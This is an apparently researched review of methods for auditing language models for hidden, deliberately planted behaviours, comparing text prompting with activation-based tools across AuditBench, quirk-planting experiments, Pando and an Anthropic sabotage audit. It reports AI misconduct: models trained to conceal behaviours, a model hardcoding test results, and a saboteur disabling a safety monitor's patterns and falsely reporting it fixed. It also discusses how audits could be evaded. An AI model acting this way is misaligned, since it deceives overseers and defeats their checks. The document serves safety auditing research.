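The agent keeps notes on every behaviour it suspects until it has written 25,000 tokens, excluding tool output. It then narrows these to at most ten candidates. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is told the planted behaviour, decides whether any candidate captures it. Sheshadri and colleagues ran 16 audits for every combination of target and tool, or 896 audits per tool.

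Allowing ten guesses raises the score, because nine wrong answers cost nothing. The instructions even tell the agent to aim for a nearly full list and to keep candidates it is less sure of. Suppose an agent that has learned nothing lists ten well-known faults of chatbots, and each independently has a 3% chance of matching the planted behaviour. At least one would match in 26% of audits:

$$1 - (1 - 0.03)^{10} \approx 0.26$$

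Lucky guesses may inflate the success rates for obvious behaviours, but they are unlikely to explain repeated success on narrow ones. Flattery would appear on many lists of guesses, but hardly anyone would guess that a model praises only Anthropic researchers. The grader also rejects vague answers.

AuditBench counts an audit as successful if the right answer is anywhere on the agent's list, but a real auditor would still have to work out which entry was right. Every target also has a planted behaviour, so the benchmark can't show how often the agent would report a hidden behaviour in a model that has none. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) uses a stricter rule for its own PRISM-4 models. Its auditor must commit to a single description or conclude that there is no hidden behaviour, so success rates under the two rules aren't comparable.

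### How often each tool led to the answer

Three of the tools are techniques that Anthropic's researchers had tried on the chocolate model: prefilling the first words of the reply, having the target write the user's message (user-turn sampling), and having it complete text without the chat format.

Each of these tools has a plain version, in which the agent writes every input itself, and an assisted version, which Sheshadri and colleagues call "scaffolded". In the scaffolded version, the agent can give a short hint about what to explore. A second copy of Haiku then writes 20 or 100 varied inputs, and the agent receives all the results together. For text completion, the inputs might include the opening of an internal memo, a diary entry and a half-finished sentence about a hidden goal.

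Another tool gives the agent the results of Petri, the automated auditor that Talaei and colleagues also used. Petri holds about 318 conversations with each target, and the agent can read summaries of the 50 most suspicious and open any of them in full.

The five remaining tools use activations. Two of them steer the target by taking the difference between its activations on two contrasting texts and adding a multiple of that difference at every token:

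$$h' = h + \alpha\,(h_{\text{positive}} - h_{\text{negative}})$$

Honesty steering uses positive texts that end in an honest reply and negative texts that end in a dishonest one. In the other kind of steering, the positive texts begin the reply in a way that invites a confession, and the negative texts begin it blandly. The agent sees the normal and steered replies side by side.

The other three tools return readings from 50 fixed prompts, such as a question about what the model is not allowed to say. The readings are sparse autoencoder features, logit-lens tokens, or descriptions from an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about activations.

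The table shows the share of audits in which the agent found the planted behaviour. The agent always had ordinary chat as well.

| Additional tool | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Plain prefilling, user-turn sampling or text completion | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri's conversations | 30.9% |
| Assisted text completion | 58.0% |
| Assisted user-turn sampling | 53.2% |
| Assisted prefilling | 51.6% |
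| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

All five internal tools did worse than the three assisted ones. The best two were activation oracles and steering towards confession, which each beat ordinary chat on eight of the 14 behaviours. Autoencoder features and the logit lens helped little.

This is a strong result for methods that use only text, but the three best tools all need control over the format. Depending on the tool, the auditor must be able to write the opening of the model's reply, insert the marker that begins a user's turn, or submit text with no chat layout. Anyone who runs an open model can do these things without examining its internals, but a commercial chat service may not allow them. Sheshadri and colleagues compare the default tools, which scored 35.5%, to what most commercial interfaces provide.

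Unusual formats alone didn't help either, since the plain versions did no better than ordinary chat. The improvement came when a second model wrote the inputs, and part of it may be due to the number and variety of those inputs. An agent with an assisted tool can get 100 replies of up to 128 tokens each by writing a one-line request, while an agent with ordinary chat has to write every message out of its 25,000 tokens. The benchmark's 13 set-ups did not include an assisted version of ordinary chat, with 100 varied questions and normal replies, which would have separated the effect of the format from that of the number and variety of inputs. Petri comes closest, but most of its standard scenarios give the model an opportunity for sabotage, which has little to do with most of the planted behaviours.

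The second copy of Haiku also had a small hint. It was told that the planted behaviour isn't harmful or toxic and relates to general worries about AI safety, while the investigator was told only that the behaviour is misaligned and concerning.

The internal tools were more limited. Their readings came from the same 50 prompts every time, so the agent couldn't ask for autoencoder features on a recipe or a policy question. None of the five tools compared the target with its base model, although most of the successes of the activation and weight methods described earlier depended on that comparison. AuditBench is therefore good evidence that assisted prompting beats these particular tools. It doesn't test the Activation Difference Lens or WeightWatch, and truncating the weight changes and adversarial decoding appeared in a later study.

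### Documents, transcripts and stronger secrecy training

Success rates differed widely between the four groups of models. Averaged over the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of audits when the target had learned its behaviour from documents and had the lighter training against confession, and in 22.2% when the target had learned from transcripts and had the stronger training.

The success of assisted text completion depended most on how the behaviour was planted. On models trained on documents, it succeeded in 86.6% of audits after the lighter secrecy training and 82.6% after the stronger training. Its overall success rate was 58.0% and the four groups are the same size, so it must have averaged about 31% on models trained on transcripts. This is probably because a model trained on documents about PRISM-4 continues a raw passage with similar text that describes the behaviour.

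The internal tools also helped in only one of the four groups. The next table gives their average success rate relative to ordinary chat.

| How the target learned its behaviour | Training against confession | Effect of the five internal tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Lighter | +6.7 points |
| Documents | Stronger | −3.5 points |
| Transcripts | Lighter | Less than 1 point |
| Transcripts | Stronger | −3.8 points |

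In the first group, 40.2% of audits succeeded with ordinary chat and 46.9% with the internal tools. The second figure is an average that includes honesty steering, which did 11 points worse than ordinary chat. The other four tools must therefore have averaged about 51%, or 11 points better than ordinary chat, though only on the models that were easiest to audit.

In the last group, nine of the 12 additional tools did worse than ordinary chat, and none improved on it by more than 2.1 percentage points. Each success rate comes from 224 audits, so a rate of 22% would have a standard error of about 2.8 points even if all the audits were independent. The best gain is therefore indistinguishable from zero. On these models, neither unusual ways of prompting nor readings of activations measurably helped the agent.

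Sheshadri and colleagues tuned the tools on 12 of the models, which covered six behaviours and had all received the lighter training. They also included these models in the final results. The tuning may partly explain why the internal tools looked worse after the stronger training, but it can't be the full explanation, because half of the 12 had learned from transcripts, and in that group the internal tools made almost no difference.

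### From a clue to a correct answer

Two of the behaviours show how a tool can help an agent find them. In one, the model is sceptical of attempts to regulate AI, but only when discussing specific legislation. When the model had been trained on documents and given the lighter secrecy training, an agent limited to ordinary chat found this behaviour in one of 16 audits, while an agent with autoencoder features found it in eight. The features concerned AI governance, regulation and criticism of government, so the agent asked about AI policy until it noticed that the model opposed rules for AI in particular.

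However, internal access wasn't essential in this case. Activation oracles led to the answer in 14 of 16 audits, and assisted prefilling and assisted text completion each did so in 15. This model was also one of the 12 used to adjust the tools, so the autoencoder might do worse on a new behaviour of the same kind.

A model with the other behaviour, which Sheshadri and colleagues call Contextual Optimism, gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treats everyone else normally. Agents using ordinary chat rarely found it, and no internal tool helped. With assisted user-turn sampling, the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 audits of the model trained on documents and 14 of 16 audits of the model trained on transcripts. Both models had received lighter secrecy training. When the target wrote the user's side of the conversation, it invented people who worked at Anthropic. In one example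 from the blog post, the invented user says "I'm working at Anthropic on AI safety". The agent then posed as a researcher from one AI company after another and found that the target gave special treatment only to Anthropic's researchers.

User-turn sampling surprisingly worked on the model trained on transcripts. The model had apparently learned what its users were like, even though its training had scored only the assistant's replies. The method suits this behaviour because the trigger is something users say about themselves, that they work at Anthropic. The internal tools took their readings from general questions about hidden goals, which include no such claim, so the activations may have contained no sign of the trigger.

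An investigator can get useful output from a tool and still give the wrong answer. Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool without an investigator. In the first test, they gave Haiku all of a tool's output in a single prompt and asked for ten guesses at the planted behaviour. In the second, a judge that knew the behaviour decided whether each piece of output would point a blind auditor towards it, and a tool passed on a given model if at least 10% of the pieces did. Some tools did well on these tests but didn't help the investigator, which the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap. Part of the gap comes from hindsight, at least in the second test, because a judge that knows the answer can recognise a relevant clue much more easily than an auditor can decide which of many possible clues to follow.

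The agent often failed to use the tools it had. In two-thirds of the audits that offered plain text completion, it never called the tool. In models trained on documents, an agent with plain text completion succeeded only about 15% of the time on behaviours that assisted text completion reliably revealed. With prefilling, the agent tended to supply words that the target would probably have written anyway, which defeats the purpose of prefilling.

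Other tools took up time that the agent would have better spent asking its own questions. Agents that read Petri's summaries sent the target about a third as many messages as agents with ordinary chat. Half of these agents used their messages to test ideas from the summaries, such as a drive for self-preservation, which agents without Petri almost never considered. Petri's effect varied by behaviour. It raised the number of audits in which the agent identified deference to mistaken users from 17 to 41 out of 64, but lowered the number in which it identified withholding information to protect animals from 60 to 37.

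Honesty steering misled the agent more directly, because steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have. The way the researchers computed the steering direction may explain this. They used a single pair of conversations in which an assistant has instructions to play down parents' worries about their children, and a user asks whether it was designed to dismiss concerns. The assistant admits this in the honest version and denies it in the dishonest one. The difference between the two represents admitting to a harmful purpose as well as honesty, so adding it to the target's activations could produce confessions whether or not the target has anything to confess.

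In other audits, the agent had the right clue but misread it. One target hardcodes the expected test results when a programming problem is impossible and presents this as a complete solution. The autoencoder returned features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and never tried an impossible problem. Another target becomes more enthusiastic as a conversation continues. Petri's summaries described exactly this behavior, but agents interpreted it as sycophancy and got no credit.

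These are partly failures of a small model, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap may narrow as agents improve. They also had to filter the output of the autoencoder and the activation oracles in several stages before an agent could use it. A low score for an internal tool in AuditBench can therefore mean that the activations contained no clue, that the filters removed the clue, or that Haiku didn't follow it up.

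### Race, gender and age bias in medical models

Agents in a later experiment could read activations on prompts where the hidden behaviour was active. Wang, Bau and Wallace trained Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, on multiple-choice medical questions with one of three biases:

- If the patient is Asian, the model prefers a low dose.
- If the patient is a woman, it diagnoses rheumatoid arthritis.
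- If the patient is 19, 23 or 28 years old, it recommends aggressive treatment.

Wang and colleagues trained 603 candidate models with different recipes and kept the 163 that showed the bias often enough with the trigger and rarely enough without it. For the race and age biases, a model had to choose the biased answer in at least 60% of cases with the trigger and at most 30% without it. The researchers trained the models only to pick an answer but asked them to think step by step during the audit, so any reasoning the models wrote had not been taught in training.

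The auditor was Gemma 4 31B, an open model. The researchers told it that the target was a medical model that might be biased, so the audit was only partly untargeted. It began with ten of the target's answers, three of which showed the bias. The researchers matched the accuracy of the biased and ordinary answers so that the auditor couldn't find the bias just by looking for what the wrong answers had in common. The auditor could then write its own medical cases, with a limit of 15 turns and 40,000 tokens, and had to finish with a single conclusion. A judge graded this conclusion from 1 to 5, which is a stricter test than a list of ten guesses.

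In some audits, the investigator also had one of three internal tools: honesty steering, autoencoder features or the Jacobian lens. It saw the tool's output next to each of the ten answers and could use two turns to request more. The investigator could read the target's written reasoning in every audit, so the comparison measures what a tool adds to text access.

The race bias was the easiest to recover and the age bias the hardest. All three tools raised the average grade for race, but they tended to hinder the auditor on age, where honesty steering lowered the average grade by 0.21 points on a scale of 1 to 5. This effect is small, but a tool that requires full access to a model should at least not make the audit worse.

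The models' written reasoning explains much of the difference between the biases. Wang and colleagues measured how often a model that gave the biased answer also used the patient's race, gender or age as a reason:

| Bias | Models | Biased answers that give it as a reason |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 61 | 79% |
| Gender | 59 | 44% |
| Age | 43 | 9% |

Across all 163 models, this share correlated at 0.79 with the grade of the auditor without internal tools. An auditor with text access did well when the model wrote down its reason and badly otherwise. The internal tools were most useful for race, where the text already revealed most of the answer. They did not make up for the missing explanations in the age models, where an auditor would most want help.

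In one of the race audits, the auditor used both the target's text and its activations. The target chose the lowest dose for a 35-year-old Asian man and wrote that genetic differences might affect his metabolism. The Jacobian lens returned "Asians" and "ethnicity", along with "dosage", "minimal" and "smaller". The auditor concluded that the model gave doses that were too low when it had these words, but otherwise reported only that the model departed dangerously from standard practice. The lens raised the average grade for this model from 3.44 to 4.44.

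On one of the age models, steering instead made the auditor perform worse. Without steering, the auditor recognised in every audit that the model chose the most aggressive treatment, and its average grade was 3.11. One of the ten opening cases mentioned that a patient had started valproic acid, a drug for epilepsy and bipolar disorder. The steered reply to this case invented a lithium treatment, which the normal reply didn't mention. The auditor then suspected that the model associated bipolar disorder with lithium, and in one audit it pursued only this idea. It didn't test the effect of the patient's age in any steered audit, and all of these audits received the lowest grade.

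The auditor also stopped early. Wang and colleagues encouraged it to use most of its budget, but without internal tools it spent an average of 3.4 of its 15 turns questioning the target. It spent slightly more on the age models, at 4.1 turns, and still did worst on them. With internal tools, it requested further autoencoder features in 61% of audits, more output from the Jacobian lens in 56% and more steered replies in 25%. It usually had at least ten turns left and could have used them to test the lithium idea and then vary the patient's age, so the false lead might have hurt a more persistent auditor's performance less.

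## How the design of the test changes the result

In AuditBench, tools that read a model's internals helped only with the models that were easiest to audit, so any verdict on those tools depends partly on how the experimenters planted the behaviours. Planted behaviours may be easier to read from internals than behaviours that arise by accident, which would make such tools look better than they are. Weak prompting can also make them look better, because they may then reveal something that a better prompt would have brought out anyway.

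### Asking a language model about activations

To build an activation oracle, which answers questions about another model's activations, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, start with a copy of the model under investigation and finetune it to accept activations as part of its prompt. The auditor runs the target on some text and records its activations $v_1,\dots,v_K$ at one layer. He then gives the oracle a prompt containing $K$ placeholder tokens and a question in plain English. At an early layer, the software adds each recorded activation to the oracle's own activation $h_i$ at the matching placeholder:

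$$h_i' = h_i + \lVert h_i\rVert\,\frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i\rVert}$$

The scaling gives the added vector the same norm as $h_i$, so the auditor can insert either raw activations or the difference between two models' activations.

The oracle learns from about a million examples. In some it answers questions about instructions given to a chatbot, in others yes-or-no questions about a text, and in the rest it predicts the words just before or after the recorded passage. None of the training activations come from a finetuned model, so using the oracle in an audit assumes that it also works on finetuned models.

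It does carry over to some extent. In one test, 20 models gave hints about a secret word that they had learned never to say. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that reads a model's internals. But on one of the three kinds of secret that Karvonen and colleagues tested, a text-only method did better than the oracle.

Oracle answers can be hard to interpret. Karvonen and colleagues found that the oracle often guesses wrongly and rarely indicates that it is unsure. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes how an oracle can also reconstruct the original text from the activations and answer from that. If the text was a question about lasagne, the auditor learns nothing new from an answer that mentions Italian food. If the oracle fails to name a concept, the concept may still be present in the activations, as *When Activation Oracles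 Learn Not to Read* (2026) points out.

### The same quirk, planted in seven ways

Szablewski and colleagues tested whether the way a quirk is planted affects how easily internals reveal it. Besides the submarine and Italian-food quirks, they used a set of eight false facts about baking cakes. They trained each quirk into two models with about a billion parameters, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3, in seven ways:

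- finetuning on demonstrations, with or without an equal amount of unrelated data
- finetuning on synthetic documents, with or without unrelated data
- direct preference optimisation on pairs of answers, with or without unrelated data
- "integrated" training, which places the quirk inside a normal round of preference training

The first six methods add the quirk to a finished chat model, as most experimenters do. For the integrated method, the researchers used OLMo's public training data to repeat the preference stage of its original training, with the quirk in between 1.2% and 2.4% of roughly 378,000 pairs. They gave Gemma a similar round of training. This method is closer to how a real model might pick up a habit that nobody intended.

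Combining three quirks, two base models and seven methods gives 42 models. Another 14 are the baking models retrained with the training data in a different order, and five more learned the submarine quirk from newly generated data, for a total of 61.

A model that shows its quirk more often may be easier to audit for that reason alone. Szablewski and colleagues therefore adjusted the learning rate and the amount of training until all versions of a quirk appeared at similar rates. They measured these rates on 435 prompts that should trigger the quirk. Among the OLMo models, the false baking facts appeared in 23% to 31% of replies, the Italian preference in 9% to 15%, and submarines in 75% to 81%. On prompts unrelated to the quirk, the rate never exceeded 1% in the models used for the main results.

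The models' expression rates are closely matched in percentage points but less so in relative terms. Ordinary OLMo already favours Italian food in 3% of replies, so training added about 6 points in the weakest Italian model and nearly 12 in the strongest. Expression rates alone still can't explain the differences that follow, because the integrated models were among the hardest to read but didn't have the lowest expression rates.

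### How much the scores varied

For the oracle test, the researchers recorded how each model's activations differed from those of an earlier checkpoint on 20 prompts unrelated to the quirks. The oracle described these differences, and a language model that wasn't given the quirk used the descriptions to guess what the training had done. Two judges scored each guess, and one gave credit for the right topic alone. The result for each model comes from whichever of two layers scored better, and a real auditor would have no way to tell which layer that was.

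The researchers also used the quirky models as teachers. They trained a fresh copy of the other base model on a teacher's replies until the student showed the quirk about as often as its teacher. The table gives the average share of correct verdicts.

| Models | Oracle success |
|---|---|
| All seven training methods | 41.1% |
| Integrated training only | 10.8% |
| Students of models trained on demonstrations | 28.9% |
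| Students of models trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Students of models given preference training afterwards | 6.0% |
| Students of integrated models | 4.8% |

If the 41.1% average counts each model equally, the six methods that add the quirk afterwards must have averaged about 47%, more than four times the result for integrated training. An auditing method could therefore look useful on the usual test models but fail on a model that acquired the same quirk during normal training.

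Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the usual models are easy to read partly because their finetuning data has an unnatural style. A student learns from replies in its teacher's ordinary style, so it may acquire the quirk without the unnatural style. However, students whose teachers were only instructed to act out the quirk were comparatively easy to read. Some of these students also showed the quirk on unrelated prompts, so the reason for the difference isn't clear.

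The logit lens gave even more uneven results. The researchers applied it to the average difference in activations and added up the probability of the quirk-related words among the top 100 tokens. These are the scores for the OLMo models that mention submarines:

| Training | Quirk rate | Second-to-last layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated | 80.5% | 1.2% | 3.4% |
| Preference pairs, mixed with other data | 77.5% | 7.3% | 9.5% |
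| Preference pairs only | 74.9% | 10.1% | 20.8% |
| Demonstrations, mixed with other data | 76.6% | 0.8% | 16.2% |
| Demonstrations only | 75.2% | 0.3% | 68.7% |

At the last layer, the highest score is 20 times the lowest, and the model that mentioned submarines most often has the lowest. The model trained only on demonstrations has by far the highest score at the last layer but the lowest at the second-to-last. Two experimenters who each looked at a different one of these layers would draw opposite conclusions about which model was easier to audit.

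The Jacobian lens can't score worse than the other lens on these five models, because the two are identical at the last layer and each model's score comes from its best layer. Similar results from the two lenses therefore only weakly confirm each other. To test steering, Szablewski and colleagues had a language model guess the quirk from steered and ordinary replies, much as Minder and colleagues did. They report the graded results only in charts, which again show scores differing widely between training methods, with the integrated models lowest or second lowest for every quirk.

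With the logit lens, the integrated Italian-food model scored highest of the seven OLMo versions, at 2.4%, which seems to contradict this pattern. But that score came from the middle layer, where the researchers report that only the submarine quirk ever scored above the noise. They estimated the noise by having the judge for one quirk score models trained on a different quirk.

Sparse autoencoders gave so little signal that the researchers left them out of the main results. On unrelated prompts, one of 12 models scored above a noise threshold meant to exclude 95% of chance results. With 12 independent tries, chance alone would produce at least one such score 46% of the time.

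### What else changed the scores

Adding unrelated data had no consistent effect on the oracle's success once the researchers held the quirk's rate constant. It lowered success in two of eight OLMo comparisons, raised it in two and made little difference in four. Minder and colleagues had found that such data reliably weakens the trace that the Activation Difference Lens reads, but in their experiments the data also weakened some of the planted beliefs.

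Models that learned about submarines from newly generated data were harder to read with the logit lens and steering than models trained on adapted versions of existing conversations, even though the training methods and the quirk were the same. The choice of base model affected which training methods produced the most readable models. Reordering the training data made little difference, but the researchers checked this only on the baking quirk, whose scores were already low.

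The experiment used small models with harmless quirks, which limits what it can show about systems in use. An oracle is normally a copy of the model it reads, so a small model also gets a weak oracle. That could lower every score, but it wouldn't obviously explain why integrated models scored so much lower than others read in the same way. A deceptive objective in a large model might leave a clearer or fainter trace than a preference for risotto, and the experiment doesn't show which. The result for integrated models also comes from six models and a single stage of training.

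The low scores for the baking facts don't show that the earlier successes were mistaken. Minder and colleagues' agent did well on models trained on tens of thousands of documents about false facts. To keep the quirk rates equal, Szablewski and colleagues gave the OLMo baking models only 960 documents, or 1,440 texts when they mixed in unrelated data. After this training, fewer than a third of suitable replies contained a false fact. Such lightly trained models would probably be harder to interpret with any method, though the comparison between training methods is sound.

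The experiment also can't show that examining a model's internals works better than reading its outputs. As a check, the researchers had a language model read ordinary replies to 20 prompts that avoided the quirks' subjects, and it rarely found anything. They left out the submarine models trained on documents because this check worked too well on the OLMo versions. But an auditor with text access could ask 100 open questions about what to eat and expect about 12 replies favouring Italian dishes from a typical quirky model, compared with three from ordinary OLMo.

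Methods that read logits probably have the same problem with unrealistic test models. The results for submarines varied most at the last layer, where the logit lens applies nearly the same calculation that produces the model's logits. Diff Mining relies on those logits, so its success on heavily finetuned models may also fail to carry over to integrated ones, on which nobody has tried it.

### When better questioning looks like internal access

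An agent with a tool for inspecting a model's internals may outperform an agent without one only because the second agent asked poor questions. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) call this the elicitation confounder and build a benchmark to control for it. They trained 720 copies of a small Gemma model to make yes-or-no decisions, each in one of three settings: buying a car, choosing a film or judging whether a request violates a policy.

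Each input has ten labelled fields, such as a car's price, colour and condition. The hidden rule is a decision tree that uses between one and four of them. A simple rule might be to buy the car only if it is used, while a more complex one might also check the price and fuel economy. All the models follow their rules with more than 95% accuracy. They differ in how they explain their decisions:

- Some learned to give the true reason after each answer.
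- Some learned to give a confident but false reason, based on fields that the rule doesn't use.
- Some learned to answer without giving any reason.

Every auditor sees the same ten randomly chosen inputs with the model's decisions. One auditor gets nothing else. Another also gets the text the model writes after "yes, because" or "no, because", and the others each get the output of one internal tool on the same ten inputs. GPT-5.1 then writes the rule it infers, and GPT-4.1 uses that rule to predict the model's decisions on 90 further inputs. The score is the share it predicts correctly.

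Zhong and colleagues also derive a limit on how much an internal tool can add. Let $D$ be the ten examples, $V$ the model's explanation, $W$ the tool's output, $X$ a new input and $Y$ the model's decision on it. If $\text{Acc}^\star$ is the highest accuracy that any predictor could reach with the information in brackets, then

$$0 \le \text{Acc}^\star(D,V,W) - \text{Acc}^\star(D,V) \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,I(Y;W \mid D,V,X)}$$

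The term $I$ measures how much information about the decision the tool's output adds to what the auditor already knows. If the explanation gives the whole rule, $I$ is zero and no internal tool can help an ideal predictor. It may still help a real auditor, because it can help him notice something he missed in the examples.

### When gradients help

The most successful internal tools use gradients, which measure how much a small change in the input would affect the decision. For each input token $t$, represented inside the model by a vector $e_t$, the plain version computes how sensitive the gap between the "yes" and "no" logits is to that vector. It then adds up the results for all the tokens in a field $f$:

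$$S_f(x) = \sum_{t\in f}\left\lVert \frac{\partial\,(\ell_{\text{yes}}(x)-\ell_{\text{no}}(x))}{\partial e_t}\right\rVert$$

A variant called relevance patching changes how the calculation passes backwards through the layers. In a model that recommended any used car, it correctly scored the car's condition highest, at 7.85, but only slightly above the price, at 6.82. The colour scored 0.91.

The table shows how accurately each auditor predicted the decisions. The last row gives the accuracy of a program that samples many decision trees and takes a vote among those that fit the ten examples.

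| Information beyond the ten examples | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Plain gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| None, with a search over decision trees | 77.1% | 76.3% | 78.5% |

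When the model explained itself truthfully, asking for the explanation worked at least as well as any tool that examined its internals. When the explanation was false, an auditor given the explanation did slightly worse than one given only the examples. Relevance patching improved on the examples alone by 3.7 points when the explanation was false and by 4.7 points when the model gave none. The logit lens, autoencoder features and a method that traces the model's internal circuits made no reliable difference.

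The last row weakens the case that gradients provide new information. The program doesn't use the model's internals, yet it predicts about as well as the auditor with plain gradients, and almost as well as relevance patching when the explanations are false. It does have an advantage, because its design correctly assumes that the rule is a decision tree. Gradients may therefore help partly by letting the language model make better use of the ten examples.

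Gradients have a clearer advantage in identifying which fields matter. Zhong and colleagues measured this with F1, which penalises both missed fields and wrongly named ones. Without explanations, relevance patching scored 78.4%, compared with 68.0% for the tree search and 61.6% for the language model with examples alone. Knowing the right fields improves predictions only to a limited extent, because the auditor must also find the thresholds, such as the price above which the model answers no.

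Zhong and colleagues then examined why the other tools failed. They measured each tool's score for every field and calculated how much of the variation depended on whether the rule used the field. The share was about 56% for relevance patching and about 2% for a version of the logit lens that scores field names. For the logit lens, 47% of the variation depended on which field was being scored. It was mostly detecting that the prompt mentioned a price or a colour, which the auditor could already see. The researchers also had a coding agent search for a better tool. It tried 78 designs over about 25 hours, and the best one beat relevance patching by only one or two points.

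Internal tools helped less as the number of examples grew. With three examples, relevance patching led by about 10 points when explanations were absent or false, but the gap narrowed as Zhong and colleagues raised the number to 50. An auditor can usually ask far more than ten questions and base each one on earlier answers, which this test didn't allow. Gradients would probably help less in such an audit, at least for rules this simple.

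### Why this is prediction and not discovery

The auditor in this test starts with most of the information that an untargeted audit has to find. He knows that the model makes a yes-or-no decision, and he has examples of that decision and a list of ten fields that could affect it. Someone auditing the chocolate model would have to discover that recipes were worth examining.

To use gradients, an auditor must also choose an output to explain. Gradients can show which words in a prompt made "yes" more likely than "no", but not which unknown behaviour to investigate. The method would be more useful after the auditor has noticed a suspicious reply. If a model praised some people's work too warmly, for example, gradients might show that the word "Anthropic" in the prompt was responsible.

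The benchmark is still informative about the tools that failed. If the logit lens and autoencoder features don't help when the auditor knows where to look and the rule is simple, auditors can't assume that their output will explain a harder behaviour. The tools might suggest a topic, but this test doesn't measure that. The auditors also couldn't compare the model with its base model.

### What a fair comparison needs

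An experiment that measures the value of internal access should give every auditor the same ordinary outputs, including the same number of replies and the same access to the base model. Zhong and colleagues criticise AuditBench for not limiting queries. AuditBench did limit how much its investigator could write, but the assisted tools still returned far more replies than ordinary chat. Steering also produces extra text. To check whether this explained their results, Szablewski and colleagues halved the number of replies of each kind that the reader received, to match the total without steering, and the results hardly changed.

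Tests should also vary the number of questions the auditor can ask. A tool that helps after three questions but not after 50 saves the auditor some effort, while one that still helps after thousands may be detecting something that the model's outputs don't reveal. The auditor without internal access should also have good prompts, such as ones that let the model complete raw text or write the user's turn.

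When an experiment compares ways of planting a behaviour, the resulting models should show that behaviour equally often. This matching isn't needed when comparing auditing methods on the same model, because they all face the same behaviour. AuditBench didn't match the rates across training methods, so its finding that behaviours are easier to detect when trained in through documents than through demonstrations may partly reflect how often each model shows them. Experimenters should also measure how often the behaviour appears without its trigger, as Wang and colleagues recommend.

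Testing several training methods matters more than repeating the audit of one model. Suppose an experiment covers $m$ models with $r$ audits of each. If success rates differ between models with standard deviation $\sigma_m$, and individual audits vary around their model's rate with standard deviation $\sigma_a$, the average success rate has a standard error of

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_m^2}{m} + \frac{\sigma_a^2}{mr}}$$

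If, for example, $\sigma_m = 0.3$ and $\sigma_a = 0.4$, the standard error is about 15 percentage points with 100 audits of each of four models, but about 5 points with ten audits of each of 40 models. Both experiments involve 400 audits. Even 40 models are a poor sample if the same training recipe produced them all, because that recipe may make the hidden objectives or biases in all of them similarly easy or hard to detect.

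A fair comparison also needs clean models with ordinary finetuning, like the controls of Petrowitsch and colleagues. A method that flags 60% of models with a hidden behaviour is almost useless if it also flags 50% of those without one, whereas rates of 40% and 2% would give real evidence. The work on quirks estimated noise by having judges score oracle results from models trained on a different quirk. The judges found some false matches, nearly all from one prompt about a future ruled by intelligent machines.

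None of the experiments that compare several methods on the same models meets all these conditions. Zhong and colleagues equalised the outputs but used one training method and no clean models. Szablewski and colleagues varied the training and matched the expression rates, but they didn't seriously test an auditor with text access. Petrowitsch and colleagues included clean controls but trained only one version of most backdoors with ordinary examples.

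A better test would be fairly easy to run, because Szablewski and colleagues have released their models and training data. They also retrained both base models through the same preference stage without any quirk, a starting point for clean controls. Researchers could give one investigator a fixed number of prompts, add Diff Mining or an activation oracle in separate runs, and compare the investigator's answers on the quirky and clean models.

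## Audits of production models and behaviours nobody planted

A developer about to release a model has no list of planted behaviours to check an audit against. Some findings are still easy to confirm, like the extra tables in the preview version of Gemini, which the researchers counted. An audit that finds nothing is harder to interpret, because the model may be sound or the audit may be weak. Anthropic tried to separate these possibilities by running its pre-release audit on models it had deliberately trained to misbehave.

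### Testing an audit on known saboteurs

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic. They instructed a version with knowledge of the company's internal code to do harm, deleted the instruction and the model's private planning from the resulting conversations, and finetuned on the rest. For two of the saboteurs, the instruction was to sabotage subtly. One of these was also trained on synthetic documents about a Claude that turns against Anthropic after seeing the company behave unethically. For the third, the instruction was to do as much damage as possible. The study also included two benign models, the starting version and a copy trained on documents about the principles Claude should follow.

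For the audit, the automated auditor Petri first generated about 2,100 conversations from about 700 starting instructions. Samuel Bowman, who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to read the results and classify the five models. He classified all five correctly, putting the probability of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each benign model.

Random guessing would get all five right one time in 32, but the conversations are better evidence than the score. One saboteur received an urgent request to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing. It changed the functions that load the monitor's patterns for deception and self-preservation so that they returned empty lists, then reported that the service was fixed.

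Petri's overall report and average scores exposed only the saboteur trained to do maximum damage. Petri had usually scored and summarised individual conversations with the other two correctly, but its overall report left these findings out. The averages didn't reveal them because the benign models also behaved erratically and a few high scores barely change an average. If ten conversations out of 2,000 score 10 for sabotage and the rest average 2, the overall average is only 2.04. Bowman found the evidence by reading the highest-scoring conversations, including those that Petri had rated as bizarre.

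Treutlein and colleagues note that Petri alone would have caught all three saboteurs if they had been compared with the released Sonnet 4.5, which scores much lower for misbehaviour. But the two benign models also scored higher than the released version, so that comparison would have made them look suspicious too.

The audit used only text, including the models' private reasoning and replies whose first words the auditor had supplied. It worked partly because the sabotaging models did not try to evade it. One of them wrote in its reasoning that its hidden goal was to sabotage Anthropic. The AuditBench models, by contrast, had been trained not to confess, and the investigator missed their behaviours in most audits. The sabotage also spread to coding tasks unrelated to Anthropic, which gave Bowman more chances to see it. He also knew he was looking for sabotage, so the audit was only partly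 untargeted.

A model that sabotaged its work only through plausible mistakes might never produce a conversation that was incriminating by itself. An auditor would have to notice that the model's work was worse on average, which Treutlein and colleagues have not seen their automated auditors do effectively. A model that recognised the audit as a test could also behave well until its release. A clean result from this procedure is therefore good evidence against overt sabotage but much weaker evidence against concealed sabotage.

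### Amplifying what changed in Claude Sonnet 4.5

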